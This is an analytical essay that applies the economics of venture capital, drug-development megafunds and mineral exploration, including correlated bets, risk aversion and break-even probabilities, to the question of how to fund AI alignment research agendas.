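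## Does an industry's survival show that its odds are rational?

Mineral explorers still spend billions of dollars a year, although by Schodde's figures they lost money as a group between 2012 and 2021. The second step of the argument from precedent is that it is rational to fund long-shot bets. One reason to believe this, even without looking at returns, is that venture capital, drug development and mineral exploration have lasted for decades. If the bets were bad, the people making them should have run out of money by now.

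### Why bad bets should disappear

Economists have long made this argument about firms in general. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) begins with Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their results. Milton Friedman concluded that economists can usually treat the survivors as if they maximised profit. Losses could remove a firm in two ways. A firm that pays for new projects out of past profits has less to spend after each loss, and a firm that depends on outside investors eventually can't find any.

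Theory supports the argument under some conditions. According to Blume and Easley, if traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible outcome, only those with correct beliefs keep their wealth in the long run. Traders sell claims on outcomes they think won't happen and buy claims on those they think will, so those with wrong beliefs end up owning almost nothing when the actual outcome arrives.

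Start-ups and mineral prospects don't trade in markets like that. It is hard to bet against a private start-up, so a sceptic can only stay out while optimists set the price. Blume and Easley show that in such incomplete markets, optimists can outlast better-informed investors by pushing prices so high that the others prefer to spend rather than save. Even where wrong beliefs do lose out, *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) describes the process as "excessively slow". Venture funds and mines take so long to show results that an investor may see only a few rounds of selection in a career.

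Survival also depends on how much is staked on each bet, not only on the average return. Suppose a bet has a 10% chance of returning 20 times the stake, and so doubles the money on average. An investor who stakes everything on ten such bets in a row can expect, on average, to end with 1,024 times the starting sum, but has only a one in ten billion chance of having anything left. The investor's wealth would grow fastest in the long run if they staked about 5% of it each time. A lasting firm may therefore have survived because it bet cautiously, whatever the average value of its bets.

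An industry can also outlive the firms in it. Gamblers lose money on average, yet casinos have never run short of customers, because new gamblers replace those who go broke. Small exploration companies can similarly keep operating as long as they find new shareholders.

### How prices and entry affect the success rate

*Startup Success Rates Are So Low Because the Rewards Are So Large*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the long odds in venture capital to a market equilibrium. Its example is Y Combinator, which pays $125,000 for 7% of each company it accepts. If a company becomes a "unicorn", a start-up worth at least $1 billion, that 7% is worth at least $70 million. At $70 million, the break-even probability is $125,000 divided by $70 million, or about 0.18%.

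The actual rate is far higher. About 5.8% of the companies that Y Combinator accepted between 2010 and 2015 became unicorns, according to Institutional Investor's *Y Combinator Dominates Startup Accelerator Programs for Investment Value*. Ballard (2023), in *Y Combinator leads the pack in exit value and unicorn creation rates*, puts the rate at nearly 5% for all companies since 2010. At 5%, the stake is worth $3.5 million on average, or 28 times its cost, compared with 280 times at a rate of 50%.

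Returns like that attract money. Investors bid up the price of shares and begin to fund weaker companies. If half of all start-ups became unicorns, many more people would also leave their jobs to start companies, including people with worse ideas. According to the post, this continues until investors and founders could do about as well elsewhere. A low success rate therefore reflects how much money and effort people are willing to put in, as well as how hard it is to build a company.

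Y Combinator's history fits this account. Its first batch had eight companies and a recent one had 260. Ralston (2020), in *A New Standard Deal*, says that Y Combinator originally paid about $20,000 for 6% of a company, which values the company at about $333,000. The new $125,000 deal values it at about $1.8 million, and Ralston expected the change to help fund as many as 3,000 more companies.

The return of 28 times the cost is too high because it ignores dilution. Whenever a company sells new shares, the existing owners hold a smaller fraction of it. The LessWrong post suggests that Y Combinator might lose 30% of its stake in each of five rounds, which would leave 0.7^5, or 17%, of the original holding. Y Combinator also invests another $375,000 in each company on the best terms that the next investors get. In an example from Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal*, this buys a further 2.5% of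 the company. The table below combines these figures.

| What the calculation includes | Cost | Value of the stake in a $1 billion company | Break-even probability | Average return at a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7% stake, undiluted | $125,000 | $70 million | 0.18% | 28 times |
| The 7% stake, diluted | $125,000 | $11.8 million | 1.1% | 4.7 times |
| Both investments, diluted | $500,000 | $16.0 million | 3.1% | 1.6 times |

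The last row is too pessimistic because it values every unicorn at exactly $1 billion, though some are worth far more, and every other company at nothing. However, many of the companies behind the 5% figure joined on older terms, so the table applies an old success rate to a newer price. The break-even probability still rises 17-fold from the first row to the last, with no change in how hard it is to build a company.

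Prices also affect the success rate more directly. Y Combinator's *Congratulations to the 2023 YC Top Companies!* (2023) lists more than 90 companies worth over $1 billion, and it values private companies by their latest funding round. If investors become more enthusiastic and pay twice as much for the same shares, more companies pass $1 billion even if their sales haven't changed.

More money doesn't always reach weaker ventures. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026) reports that investors put $396.1 billion into unicorns through 444 deals in the first half of 2026, compared with $340.9 billion through 1,894 deals in all of 2021. The average deal was about five times as large in 2026. Unicorns are established companies, but *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026) describes a similar pattern in much earlier rounds. The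 post is probably right that returns draw in money, but the money can go into larger bets on a few favourites instead of more bets.

### Whether an AI safety lab is harder to build than a start-up

The LessWrong post replied to *Critiques of non-existent AI safety labs*, by a writer using the name Anneal. Anneal put the success rate of Y Combinator companies at 5% and argued that an AI safety lab is far harder to build, because start-up founders can copy a method that hundreds of companies have tested and get advice from people who have succeeded. Even companies that Y Combinator calls "hard tech" usually rely on settled science. Ginkgo Bioworks, for example, did not have to work out the principles of molecular biology first. An AI safety lab has no such science to build on, fewer people to hire and perhaps less time.

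Anneal later explained that the post expressed a late-night emotion more than a set of claims. Readers could still infer from it that if 95% of start-ups fail and labs are harder, even more labs will fail. The equilibrium account undermines this inference, because the 5% success rate does not measure difficulty.

One commenter on the LessWrong post replied that difficulty still matters. New entrants lower the success rate because their companies are slightly worse, and those companies fail partly because building a valuable company is hard. The post's author agreed. Another commenter pointed out that if success at an AI safety lab is worth more than success at a typical start-up, funders should back more labs and accept a higher failure rate. By that reasoning, Anneal could be right to expect more failures, but those failures would be a sign that funders were responding sensibly to a large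 payoff.

Readers of Anneal's post mostly disputed the comparison with start-ups:

- One suggested academic research groups as a closer match for labs that live on grants, but wasn't sure how to define success for them.
- The founder of an AI safety lab argued that start-ups fail largely because so many talented people chase the same ideas. Thousands of online shops failed for every Amazon, whereas few people work on AI safety, so easier discoveries may remain.
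- Another proposed the charities started through Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme for new charities, and said that about 65% of them were at least moderately successful.

The 65% and the 5% measure very different things, because a charity can be moderately successful by running a useful programme, while a start-up has to reach $1 billion. Anneal wanted founders of AI safety labs to define success as "everyone doesn't die", which is harder to achieve than either. The lab founder's point about competition is more useful, because it gives a reason why a start-up might be less likely to succeed than a lab, even if the lab's technical problem is harder.

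### What changes when no price adjusts

If the equilibrium account is right, it supports the second step for venture capital, since investors would stop funding start-ups at prices that made them a bad bet. But the odds would be hard to copy, because they make sense only at a particular price. At a 1% chance of success, Y Combinator's diluted stake of $11.8 million is worth about $118,000 on average, so an investor should buy it for $60,000 but not for $125,000.

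The cost of a research grant doesn't fall when success is less likely. ARC's researchers need much the same salaries whether their agenda has a 10% or a 1% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, and a funder who backs the agenda at worse odds doesn't receive a larger share of the benefit. A success rate of a few per cent can therefore be good enough for a start-up investor and far too low for a grant, or the reverse.

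Entry into the field doesn't adjust automatically either, because it depends heavily on a small number of grantmakers. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that grantmakers have held back the growth of new organisations, sometimes deliberately, and cites an influential 2022 memo that warned against diluting the field's quality. Either side could be right, but if funders back too many weak projects or turn down too many good ones, no change in profits will correct them.

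A funder deciding whether to expand needs to know the return on the next grant, which can be very different from the average return on past grants. Suppose a funder has made 100 grants of $1 million each, and the best 50 produced benefits worth $3 million each while the other 50 produced benefits worth $1 million each. The average return is $2 per dollar, but a new grant that does only as well as the weaker 50 will just cover its cost, and a slightly worse one will lose money.

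The average can mislead investors for the same reason. Institutional Investor puts the unicorn rate at 2.2% for Techstars and 0.3% for SOSV, two rival start-up programmes. Someone who invests in start-ups because of Y Combinator's record may end up with companies more like SOSV's.

Y Combinator may also pay less than other investors would. The Generalist, a business publication, found that Y Combinator invested at a significant discount, which had grown over the previous decade. More recent figures suggest a smaller advantage. In 2025, the median start-up raising $500,000 gave up 7% of its shares (Walker, 2025, *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms*). Y Combinator gets 9.5% for the same sum in Nathoo's example, so it pays about a quarter less for each share. Founders presumably accept this because they value its advice and contacts. An investor without that reputation would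 have to pay more for the same odds.

### How an industry can last on poor bets

The equilibrium account assumes that people leave an industry when returns are poor. But they may stay if someone else bears part of the loss, if they enjoy the gamble, or if they misjudge their chances.

Venture managers mostly invest other people's money, and they charge fees even if the investments fail. For example, a manager who charges 2% a year on a $100 million fund collects $20 million over ten years. If the fund makes a $50 million profit and the manager keeps 20% of it, that adds $10 million, so two thirds of the manager's income did not depend on the result. *The Economics of Private Equity Funds* (Metrick, 2010) analysed 238 venture capital and other private equity funds and estimated that about two thirds of managers' expected revenue likewise did not depend on performance.

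Managers still care about results, because a bad record makes it harder to raise the next fund. But a fund takes so long to pay out that a manager may raise one or two more before investors can judge the first. The fees explain why managers keep going, but not why their investors do. Investors must expect a good return to keep investing, and the median fund's recent results give them little reason to expect one.

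Founders often have more at stake than investors, because they can't spread their working lives over 20 companies. Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025) found that 88% of founders in US venture capital deals received nothing when their companies were sold, listed or closed, while the top 1% received 79% of the total value. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) estimated that the average payoff for a founder whose company attracted venture funding was $4.4 million. They calculated that a moderately cautious person with less than $700,000 would still be better off in a salaried job. A moderately cautious person here is someone who would refuse a coin flip that would either double their wealth or cut it by more than a third.

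Hall and Woodward conclude that start-ups attract people who mind risk less, have more savings, prefer running a company to working for one, or are optimistic about their products. Of these traits, only optimism necessarily involves a mistake. Someone who enjoys a small chance of a fortune, as lottery players do, can reasonably accept a bet that loses money on average. But that person's choice is no guide for a funder who wants the most benefit per dollar. Azevedo and colleagues also found that founders' returns were substantially lower than previous estimates, which suggests that founding a start-up is a worse gamble than the $4.4 million average implies.

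Professional investors may be overconfident too. Kerr and colleagues obtained records from a successful venture firm whose partners scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores cover only companies the firm backed, so the partners may still have been good at rejecting bad ones, but they could barely predict which of their investments would succeed. Success doesn't rule out overconfidence. Blume and Easley describe a model in which traders with wrong beliefs earn higher average returns because they take more risk.

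Under limited liability, shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares, so other people may bear some of a project's losses. Suppose shareholders put $1 million into a project with a 10% chance of paying them $12 million and a 90% chance of leaving $1 million in unpaid debts or clean-up costs. The shareholders gain $200,000 on average, but the project loses $700,000 on average when other people's losses are included. One commenter on Anneal's post saw a similar problem with AI safety labs, because a start-up's collapse mostly hurts people who agreed to the risk, while a lab that makes AI more dangerous harms everyone.

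Tax rules can also turn a losing bet into a profitable one if they relieve losses at a higher rate than they tax gains. For example, a $1 million bet with a 10% chance of returning $9 million loses $100,000 on average. If the investor can recover 40% of any loss but pays only 20% tax on any gain, the same bet makes $100,000 on average. Tax rules can also have the opposite effect. Azevedo and colleagues point out that founders effectively overpay tax when they can't fully offset their losses, while full refunds would insure them against failure.

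Governments also pay some of the early costs of mineral exploration and drug research, so private investors can profit from projects that would lose money if investors had to cover the whole cost.

### Social value and private returns

Public support may be justified, because investors often receive only part of the value that a successful project creates. The high returns that Alston and colleagues found for crop research, for example, went mostly to farmers and consumers, who had not funded the work. A drug can also be worth more to patients than its maker earns from it. An industry could therefore be good for society even if its investors earn poor returns.

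This reply helps the case for philanthropic funding. Suppose a $1 million project has a 5% chance of success. If it works, its backers earn $10 million and other people receive another $40 million in benefits. The backers' expected return is only $500,000, half of what they put in, so a private investor should turn the project down. The expected benefit to everyone is $2.5 million, so a philanthropist could reasonably fund it.

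Benefits to other people don't justify the appeal to investors' behaviour, though. They don't make the project a rational way for investors to seek a profit, even if investors fund it anyway. A philanthropist would need an estimate of those benefits, and investors' decision to fund the project doesn't provide one. The benefits may also be smaller than the private gains, for instance when a new drug mostly takes sales from an equally good one.

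Alignment research could well resemble the $1 million project. A method that kept a superhuman AI system under control would protect billions of people who had paid nothing for it, and its inventors could charge for only a small part of that protection. Profit-seeking investors would then not fund the work, which would give philanthropists a reason to do so.

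## Many bets against one

The average company in Schuhmacher and colleagues' sample tested 116 drugs in people over 17 years. Alignment researchers may get only one chance to align the first broadly superhuman AI system, with a few dozen agendas to draw on and a deadline they don't control. This is the first of the four differences that might make the comparison with industry invalid. How much it matters depends on how many agendas rest on the same assumption, and on whether a good bet has to be repeated to be worth making.

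### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an investor makes n independent bets, each with a probability p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Chancellor's figure for the likelihood of approval for drugs entering human trials is 6.7%. At that rate, ten bets give about a 50% chance of at least one success, and 34 give about 90%.

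Now suppose that every bet relies on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, all the bets fail. If it is true, each bet has a 13.4% chance of success, which keeps its overall chance at 6.7%. The chance of at least one success among n bets is then 0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.134)^n], which cannot exceed 50%.

| Number of bets | At least one success, independent bets | At least one success, shared assumption |
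|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 38.1% |
| 34 | 90.5% | 49.6% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50.0% |

In both cases, 34 bets produce about 2.3 successes on average. With the shared assumption, the average is about 4.6 if the assumption is true, and there are no successes if it is false. An investor who can sell every success earns the same on average either way. Someone who needs only one success is worse off with the shared assumption, because the extra successes come when one is already available.

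The danger is easy to miss when comparing bets two at a time. Any two bets in this example have a correlation of only 0.07, but the assumption they all share still caps the odds at 50%.

### A fund of 150 drugs

Fernandez, Stein and Lo (2012), in *Commercializing biomedical research through securitization techniques*, proposed funding many drug projects together to attract cautious investors. Their example is a project that costs $200 million over ten years and has a 5% chance of success. A successful drug earns $2 billion a year for ten years, which is worth $12.3 billion at launch when discounted at 10% a year. The expected payoff is 0.05 × $12.3 billion, or $615 million, about three times the cost. That is a return of 11.9% a year, but an investor in a single project loses everything 95% of the time.

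A "megafund" of 150 such projects would cost $30 billion. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least one success is 99.95%, and the expected number of successes is 7.5. The expected return is still 11.9% a year, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around their average, falls from 423% to 34.6%. For independent projects of equal size, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of projects.

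This smaller spread would let the fund borrow. Two successes are worth $24.6 billion, and the chance of getting fewer than two is 0.4%. The fund could therefore promise bondholders $24.6 billion in year ten with about the same risk of default as the safest corporate bonds. A company with only one of these projects would default 95% of the time, so hardly anyone would lend to it.

Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that real projects are almost certain to be correlated, and that perfect correlation would remove the benefit of pooling. If every pair of projects has the same correlation ρ, the fund's standard deviation is that of a single project multiplied by √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]. At a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation for 150 projects would be about 192%, and adding more projects could not bring it below 189%. If all 150 relied on one assumption with a 50% chance of being true, the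 bonds would default half the time instead of 0.4%.

For a more realistic test, Fernandez and colleagues simulated funds of cancer drugs, with a correlation of 0.2 between the drugs' values. Shareholders in a $5 billion fund of 200 early-stage drugs earned 8.9% a year on average, but lost money in 20% of the simulations. A fund can also run short of good projects. Fernandez and colleagues cite a study in which venture funds' returns peaked at sizes between $100 million and $250 million and declined above $500 million, and they suggest that bigger funds attract more mediocre opportunities.

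Most of the evidence for very large pools still comes from simulations. *The Health of Nations Fund* reports a simulated return of 12.0% a year for shareholders, with a 1.5% chance of a loss. The real fund it describes, the Global Health Investment Fund, raised $108 million, less than 1% of the proposed fund's $12.5 billion. It also backed late-stage products, which are usually less risky than drugs still in the laboratory.

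### Drugs that fail together

Lo and Siah's *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects* (2021) tested how correlation would affect a smaller fund of 23 drugs for rare diseases. Raising the correlation between drugs' chances of passing each stage from 0 to 0.4 made shareholders more likely both to lose money (24.4%, up from 10.9%) and to earn more than 25% a year (20.2%, up from 6.7%). The average return fell from 11.9% to 10.3%. Lo and Siah used 0.2 as their main assumption because they could find no estimate of the true figure.

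Drug records show that projects fail together. *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion, 2025) found 47,546 drugs aimed at only 3,464 biological targets. Companies tested 16 drugs that block one of these targets, a growth factor receptor, in 183 clinical trials, and every trial failed. Drugs can also succeed together. After early trials showed that blocking the target PD-1 or its partner, PD-L1, could work, the United States approved at least nine antibody drugs that do this.

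Conter and Ion also built portfolios by drawing drugs at random from the records. A single drug had a 79% chance of failing to win approval, while a portfolio of 20 had less than a 1% chance of containing no approved drug. This is good evidence for diversification, but the size of the benefit depends on the success rate, which was 21% in this sample. At Chancellor's 6.7% success rate, a portfolio of 20 independent drugs would still have a 25% chance of containing no approved drug.

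The benefit was smaller when the portfolios were less varied. Conter and Ion built a second set by picking targets at random and including every drug aimed at each one. In every year they studied, these portfolios had lower returns relative to their risk than portfolios of randomly chosen drugs. A drug investor therefore needs to count targets as well as drugs. Similarly, an alignment funder needs to consider how many different assumptions its research agendas rely on, not just how many agendas it funds.

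### Whether a good bet needs repeating

Pooling the 150 drug projects doesn't change their expected return. Someone who cares only about expected value would accept a single project on its own. Similarly, Karnofsky's risky grant prevents an average of 500 deaths per grant, whether a funder makes it once or a hundred times.

Many people feel differently about a single bet than about a series of them. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his colleagues a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he offered to take 100 such bets. The average gain from 100 bets is $5,000, and Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* puts the chance of an overall loss at about 1 in 2,300.

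Samuelson called this reasoning a fallacy. More bets make a loss less likely, but they also raise the largest possible loss, from $100 to $10,000. His argument assumes that the colleague maximises expected utility: he weights each outcome by its probability and by how much it matters to him, and an extra dollar may matter less as he gets richer. Stefánsson sets out the argument by working backwards:

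1. After 99 bets, the colleague faces a single bet. He refuses single bets at any level of wealth he could have reached by then, so he would rather stop.
2. Knowing this, he can treat the 99th bet as the last one, and he refuses it for the same reason.
3. Repeating the step back to the first bet shows that he should prefer no bets to 100.

The first step is open to challenge because it requires the colleague to refuse the bet whether he is $9,900 poorer or $19,800 richer. Samuelson conceded in a footnote that a long series might be worthwhile for someone who would accept the single bet at a higher income. Ross (1999) went further in *Adding Risks*, arguing that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite usual.

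Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, disagrees with Ross about what is usual. Whelan shows that if people mind a risk of a given size less as they get richer, as economists commonly assume, they need more wealth to accept a series of small bets than to accept one. In one example, a person needs at least $401 to accept one of these coin tosses and at least $1,103 to accept 11.

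Other critics question expected utility theory itself. Stefánsson reports that Lola Lopes and Matthew Rabin think it so sensible to refuse one bet but accept 100 that a theory forbidding this must be wrong. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi conclude instead that people should accept the single bet too. Stefánsson traces the dispute to the premise that if you would decline an extra bet after every possible result of the first 99, you should also decline to add it to the package in advance. A risk-averse person can reject this premise, because they may care about the spread of results from the whole package.

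Philosophers still disagree about how much the long run should count. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that a leading theory of rational risk aversion gives almost the same advice as expected utility theory if people evaluate whole courses of action. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such arguments do not defeat these theories. Maximising expected value can also go badly in the long run. As *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* points out, someone who keeps staking everything on favourable bets will almost certainly end up with nothing.

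Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets that each risked $1 to win $2. This would divide the original risk, while 100 full-size bets would add new risks. Mineral explorers do something similar when they take small shares in many drilling programmes to avoid gambler's ruin.

Making many bets is therefore useful mainly to people who would be hurt by a large loss. A funder who maximises expected value can justify funding a single alignment agenda if it is worth more than it costs. Risk aversion about money is also a poor guide here. The colleague could value his second $100 less than his first, but a foundation has no similar reason to value the second life it saves less than the first. If only two outcomes matter, catastrophe or no catastrophe, maximising expected utility means reducing the chance of catastrophe as much as possible. Some people would still refuse a single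 long shot on the separate ground that very small probabilities should be ignored.

### Whose portfolio counts

A venture fund profits only from the companies it owns, but a working alignment method would protect people no matter who paid for it. The portfolio that matters is therefore that of the whole field, so a single funder can reasonably put all its money into one long shot if other funders are covering the alternatives.

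*Why I funded PIBBSS*, a 2024 post by a grantmaker who works at MATS, applies this reasoning to a $25,000 grant. PIBBSS helps experienced researchers from outside computer science develop new approaches to AI safety. The grantmaker thought MATS had the better portfolio overall, with about half basic and half applied research, but that PIBBSS's more speculative research filled a gap left by MATS and the AI companies. Some of it had a low chance of success but might prove critical if the mainstream approach failed.

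The shared-assumption example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the field has 34 agendas that rely on the same assumption, giving it a 49.6% chance of at least one success. A 35th agenda that relies on it raises that chance by only 0.05 percentage points. An agenda with the same 6.7% chance of success but an unrelated assumption raises it by 3.4 points. Even an unrelated agenda with a 1% chance of success adds 0.5 points, ten times as much as the 35th agenda, so a funder who ranked those two by their individual odds would pick the one that adds less.

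This is a good reason to fund some unusual work, but being unusual is not enough. *Why I funded PIBBSS* says that the grantmaker does not know how to evaluate such speculative research and prefers to rely on experts. In a comment on the post, Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until that year, was not entirely happy with its research results from the first two years and thought that theorists needed more contact with experiments. The grantmaker had a related worry, that PIBBSS would drift towards mainstream work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. That would leave the field with less variety.

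Nobody knows how many independent assumptions the field's dozens of agendas rest on. Christiano thinks many current methods are highly correlated, which suggests that there are far fewer independent assumptions than agendas. Nearly all the agendas also share some assumptions, such as that developers will use a working method properly. If there is a 30% chance that they won't, technical research can't raise the chance of a good outcome above 70% unless it also makes the method easier to adopt.

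### Whether one success is enough

The formula for at least one success assumes that a single success solves the problem. A second approved drug brings a drug company more revenue, but a second working alignment method may add little if the first is reliable and everyone can use it. Extra agendas would then be worth funding mainly in case the others fail.

One success may also not be enough. If ten developers each build a superhuman system, and each has an independent 95% chance of aligning it, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60% (0.95^10). In that case, each additional developer lowers the overall odds, unlike an additional research agenda, which raises them. A plan like ARC's has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it needs several ingredients to succeed together.

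Developers must also recognise the method that works. Suppose a field produces five plausible methods, exactly one of which is sound, and nobody can tell them apart. A developer who picks one at random has only a 20% chance of choosing correctly. Drug companies use clinical trials to narrow the choice before they sell anything. An alignment portfolio gives its full benefit only if developers have a comparable way to choose, or can combine the methods safely.

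### Fewer rounds but cheaper attempts

Christiano's 10% estimate for ARC comes with a deadline, the arrival of broadly superhuman AI. An earlier deadline leaves time for fewer rounds of research. Suppose each round takes two years and tests four independent agendas, each with a 6.7% chance of success. Ten years would allow five rounds and 20 agendas, for a 75% chance of at least one success, while three years would allow only one round and four agendas, for a 24% chance.

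A funder with enough money could start all 20 agendas at once, if there were enough good ideas and researchers. But then the results of one round couldn't guide the next. If the first round shows that a shared assumption is false, researchers can try another. Trying two independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, raises the maximum chance of success from 50% to 75%. If time is short, the funder has to spread the money across different assumptions from the start, without knowing which ones will fail.

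Short timelines also change which agendas are worth funding. The project that Fernandez and colleagues imagined earns nothing for ten years, and an alignment agenda that slow would be useless to someone who expects superhuman AI in five. *Why I funded PIBBSS* lists having more time than expected among the situations in which basic research could be useful. If there is a 20% chance of having enough time for a slow agenda, and a 10% chance that it works given that time, it has a 2% chance of succeeding. Every other slow agenda depends on the same 20%, so funding many of them can't raise the chance that at least one succeeds above 20%.

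AI agents that can do research, however, make each attempt cheaper and faster. If they let a funder test 40 agendas for the price of four, the chance of at least one success rises from 24% to 94%, provided the agendas are independent and have the same odds. If the agendas all rely on the shared assumption from the first example, the chance is still just under 50%.

Cheaper attempts may not bring more successes. AI-enabled drugs have so far done better than other drugs in safety tests but not in tests of whether they work. Automated alignment research could likewise produce many well-built versions of a wrong idea. Agents based on the same AI model may also share its blind spots, so 40 of them could all make the same mistake.

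Handing the research over to AI introduces another shared assumption, that the AI is reliable. "Alignment MVPs" are AI systems just capable and trustworthy enough to take over alignment research from people, and *Why I funded PIBBSS* mentions the possibility that they don't work. If these systems are unreliable in ways that nobody notices, thousands of automated attempts could fail together. Agendas that don't depend on trusting them would then be worth more to the field than their individual odds of success would indicate.

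## How large the payoff is and how small the probability

A funder who maximises expected value can back a single long shot, but has to know roughly what success would be worth. Investors can estimate this because somebody will pay for the result. Sequoia's stake in Google reached 320 times its cost, and the drug Humira brought in nearly $200 billion. People often claim that the payoff from alignment research is human survival, which has no market price, and some add the lives of everyone who might be born afterwards, a payoff so large that almost any chance of success can look high enough to justify funding.

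### How a vast payoff lowers the bar

A bet that would return 20 times its cost breaks even at a 5% chance of success, and an investor can check that estimate against experience. If the chance really is 5%, 60 failures in a row will happen less than 5% of the time, so a run that long is a good reason to doubt the estimate. A payoff of 10,000 times the cost, Graham's figure for a big start-up winner, breaks even at 1 in 10,000, and it would take about 30,000 failures in a row to raise the same doubt. For a payoff of a trillion times the cost, it would take about three trillion. No funder will ever make that many grants, so the estimate could be badly wrong without anyone finding out.

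Some philosophers work with payoffs of this size. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They put the expected number of future lives at 10^24 or more, because even a small chance that humanity settles the galaxy adds an enormous number. They also test lower figures of 10^18 and 10^14. Their benchmark is malaria bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100, or 250,000 lives per $1 billion.

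The break-even probability for AI safety work is the chance of preventing extinction at which $1 billion would save as many lives, in expectation, as the bednets. It equals the 250,000 lives the bednets would save divided by the number of lives at stake.

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Break-even chance for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 32,000 |
| Future people, lowest estimate | 10^14 | 1 in 400 million |
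| Future people, middle estimate | 10^18 | 1 in 4 trillion |
| Future people, main estimate | 10^24 | 1 in 4 quintillion |

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, which gives the spending at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing one. At exactly 1 in 100,000, the bednets do more good than AI safety work if only living people count. On the main estimate, AI safety work does 40 trillion times as much good as the bednets. The estimated chance could then be 40 trillion times too high and the spending would still look worthwhile, so nothing anyone could learn about the research would change the decision. The infinite average return for start-ups had the same defect, since it justified paying any price.

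Mineral explorers that want only world-class deposits accept the longest odds, about 1 in 3,333, and they begin with cheap surveys. The three industries are therefore a precedent for bets with a few per cent chance of success, and perhaps for bets at one in a few thousand if the first steps cost little, but not for bets at one in a billion.

### Putting a finite price on survival

A funder can avoid relying on astronomical payoffs by counting only people who are already alive. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does this and values each life at about $10 million, the figure US agencies use when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person.

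In his model, the ratio of spending on safety to spending on everything else should equal three numbers multiplied together:

- the percentage by which risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%;
- the size of the risk;
- the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the ratio is 1.8%. His main calculation assumes that spending could halve a 1% risk, and the recommended amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

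That is far more than anyone spends, but by Jones's formula the best amount falls to zero if spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. Because the payoff is finite, evidence that the work is ineffective can count against funding it.

Even this calculation can justify paying too much, because a funder should also look for the cheapest way to get the same benefit. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) gives the example of headphones, which were worth at least $6,000 to him though he could buy an excellent pair for under $500. He therefore sets prices for removing 0.01 percentage points of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He says funders should be eager to pay about $5.4 million, roughly what they could afford for each 0.01 points if they spent all their money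 and eliminated the risk. They should refuse to pay more than about $3 billion, a limit he bases on an imagined project that employs 10 to 100 million people for decades and removes the risk entirely. He warns that a funder who pays more than this may be falling for a Pascal's mugging.

At those prices, a $1 million grant would have to reduce risk by about 1 in 54,000 to earn eager support, and by at least 1 in 30 million to be considered at all. NunoSempere's inputs are rough guesses, but the required reduction no longer shrinks whenever someone assumes a larger future.

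### Three probabilities that people confuse

A funder needs the probability that the grant changes the outcome. Arguments about AI often use a larger number instead, either the probability that AI causes a catastrophe or the probability that a research agenda succeeds. Christiano, for example, estimates a 20% risk of an AI takeover and a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals, but he estimates that ARC's next few years of work would cut the risk by perhaps 0.4 percentage points. One grant to ARC would account for only part of that reduction.

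In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Elliott Thornley uses the story of a stranger in an alley to show that whether a bet is a Pascal's mugging depends only on the chance of making a difference. The distinction between that chance and the chance of disaster matters less when deciding what a government should do, because a government can plausibly remove a large share of a large risk.

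Thornley nevertheless thinks an individual's chance is high enough, because how AI will turn out is still very uncertain and most readers are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. The first reason is sound, since effort matters most when the result could go either way. The second is weaker because influence shrinks with each step. If each of four people has a 5% chance of persuading the next, the message gets through about once in 160,000 attempts, and the last person still has to act on it. That is still a far better chance than the stranger's.

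Investors don't need to estimate the probability that their money changes the outcome. Someone who owns 1% of a successful drug gets 1% of the profit, even if another investor would have supplied the money. A philanthropist whose grant merely replaces someone else's has only freed that person's money for another use. Success rates for drugs and start-ups can therefore be compared with a research agenda's chance of success, but not with a grant's chance of changing the outcome.

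This example uses invented numbers to show how to get from one to the other. A funder is considering a $1 million grant to an agenda that will cost $100 million in total. Each chance assumes the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Assumed chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods fail, and AI is on course to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| The agenda produces a working method in time | 5% | 0.5% |
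| Developers use the method, and it prevents the catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |
| The agenda would have failed without this grant | 1% | 0.002% |

The agenda has a 1 in 500 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A grant that covers 1% of the budget has a 1 in 50,000 chance, assuming it contributes 1% of the agenda's chance of success. The grant's true figure is close to zero if another funder would have provided the money, and much higher if the agenda would collapse without it.

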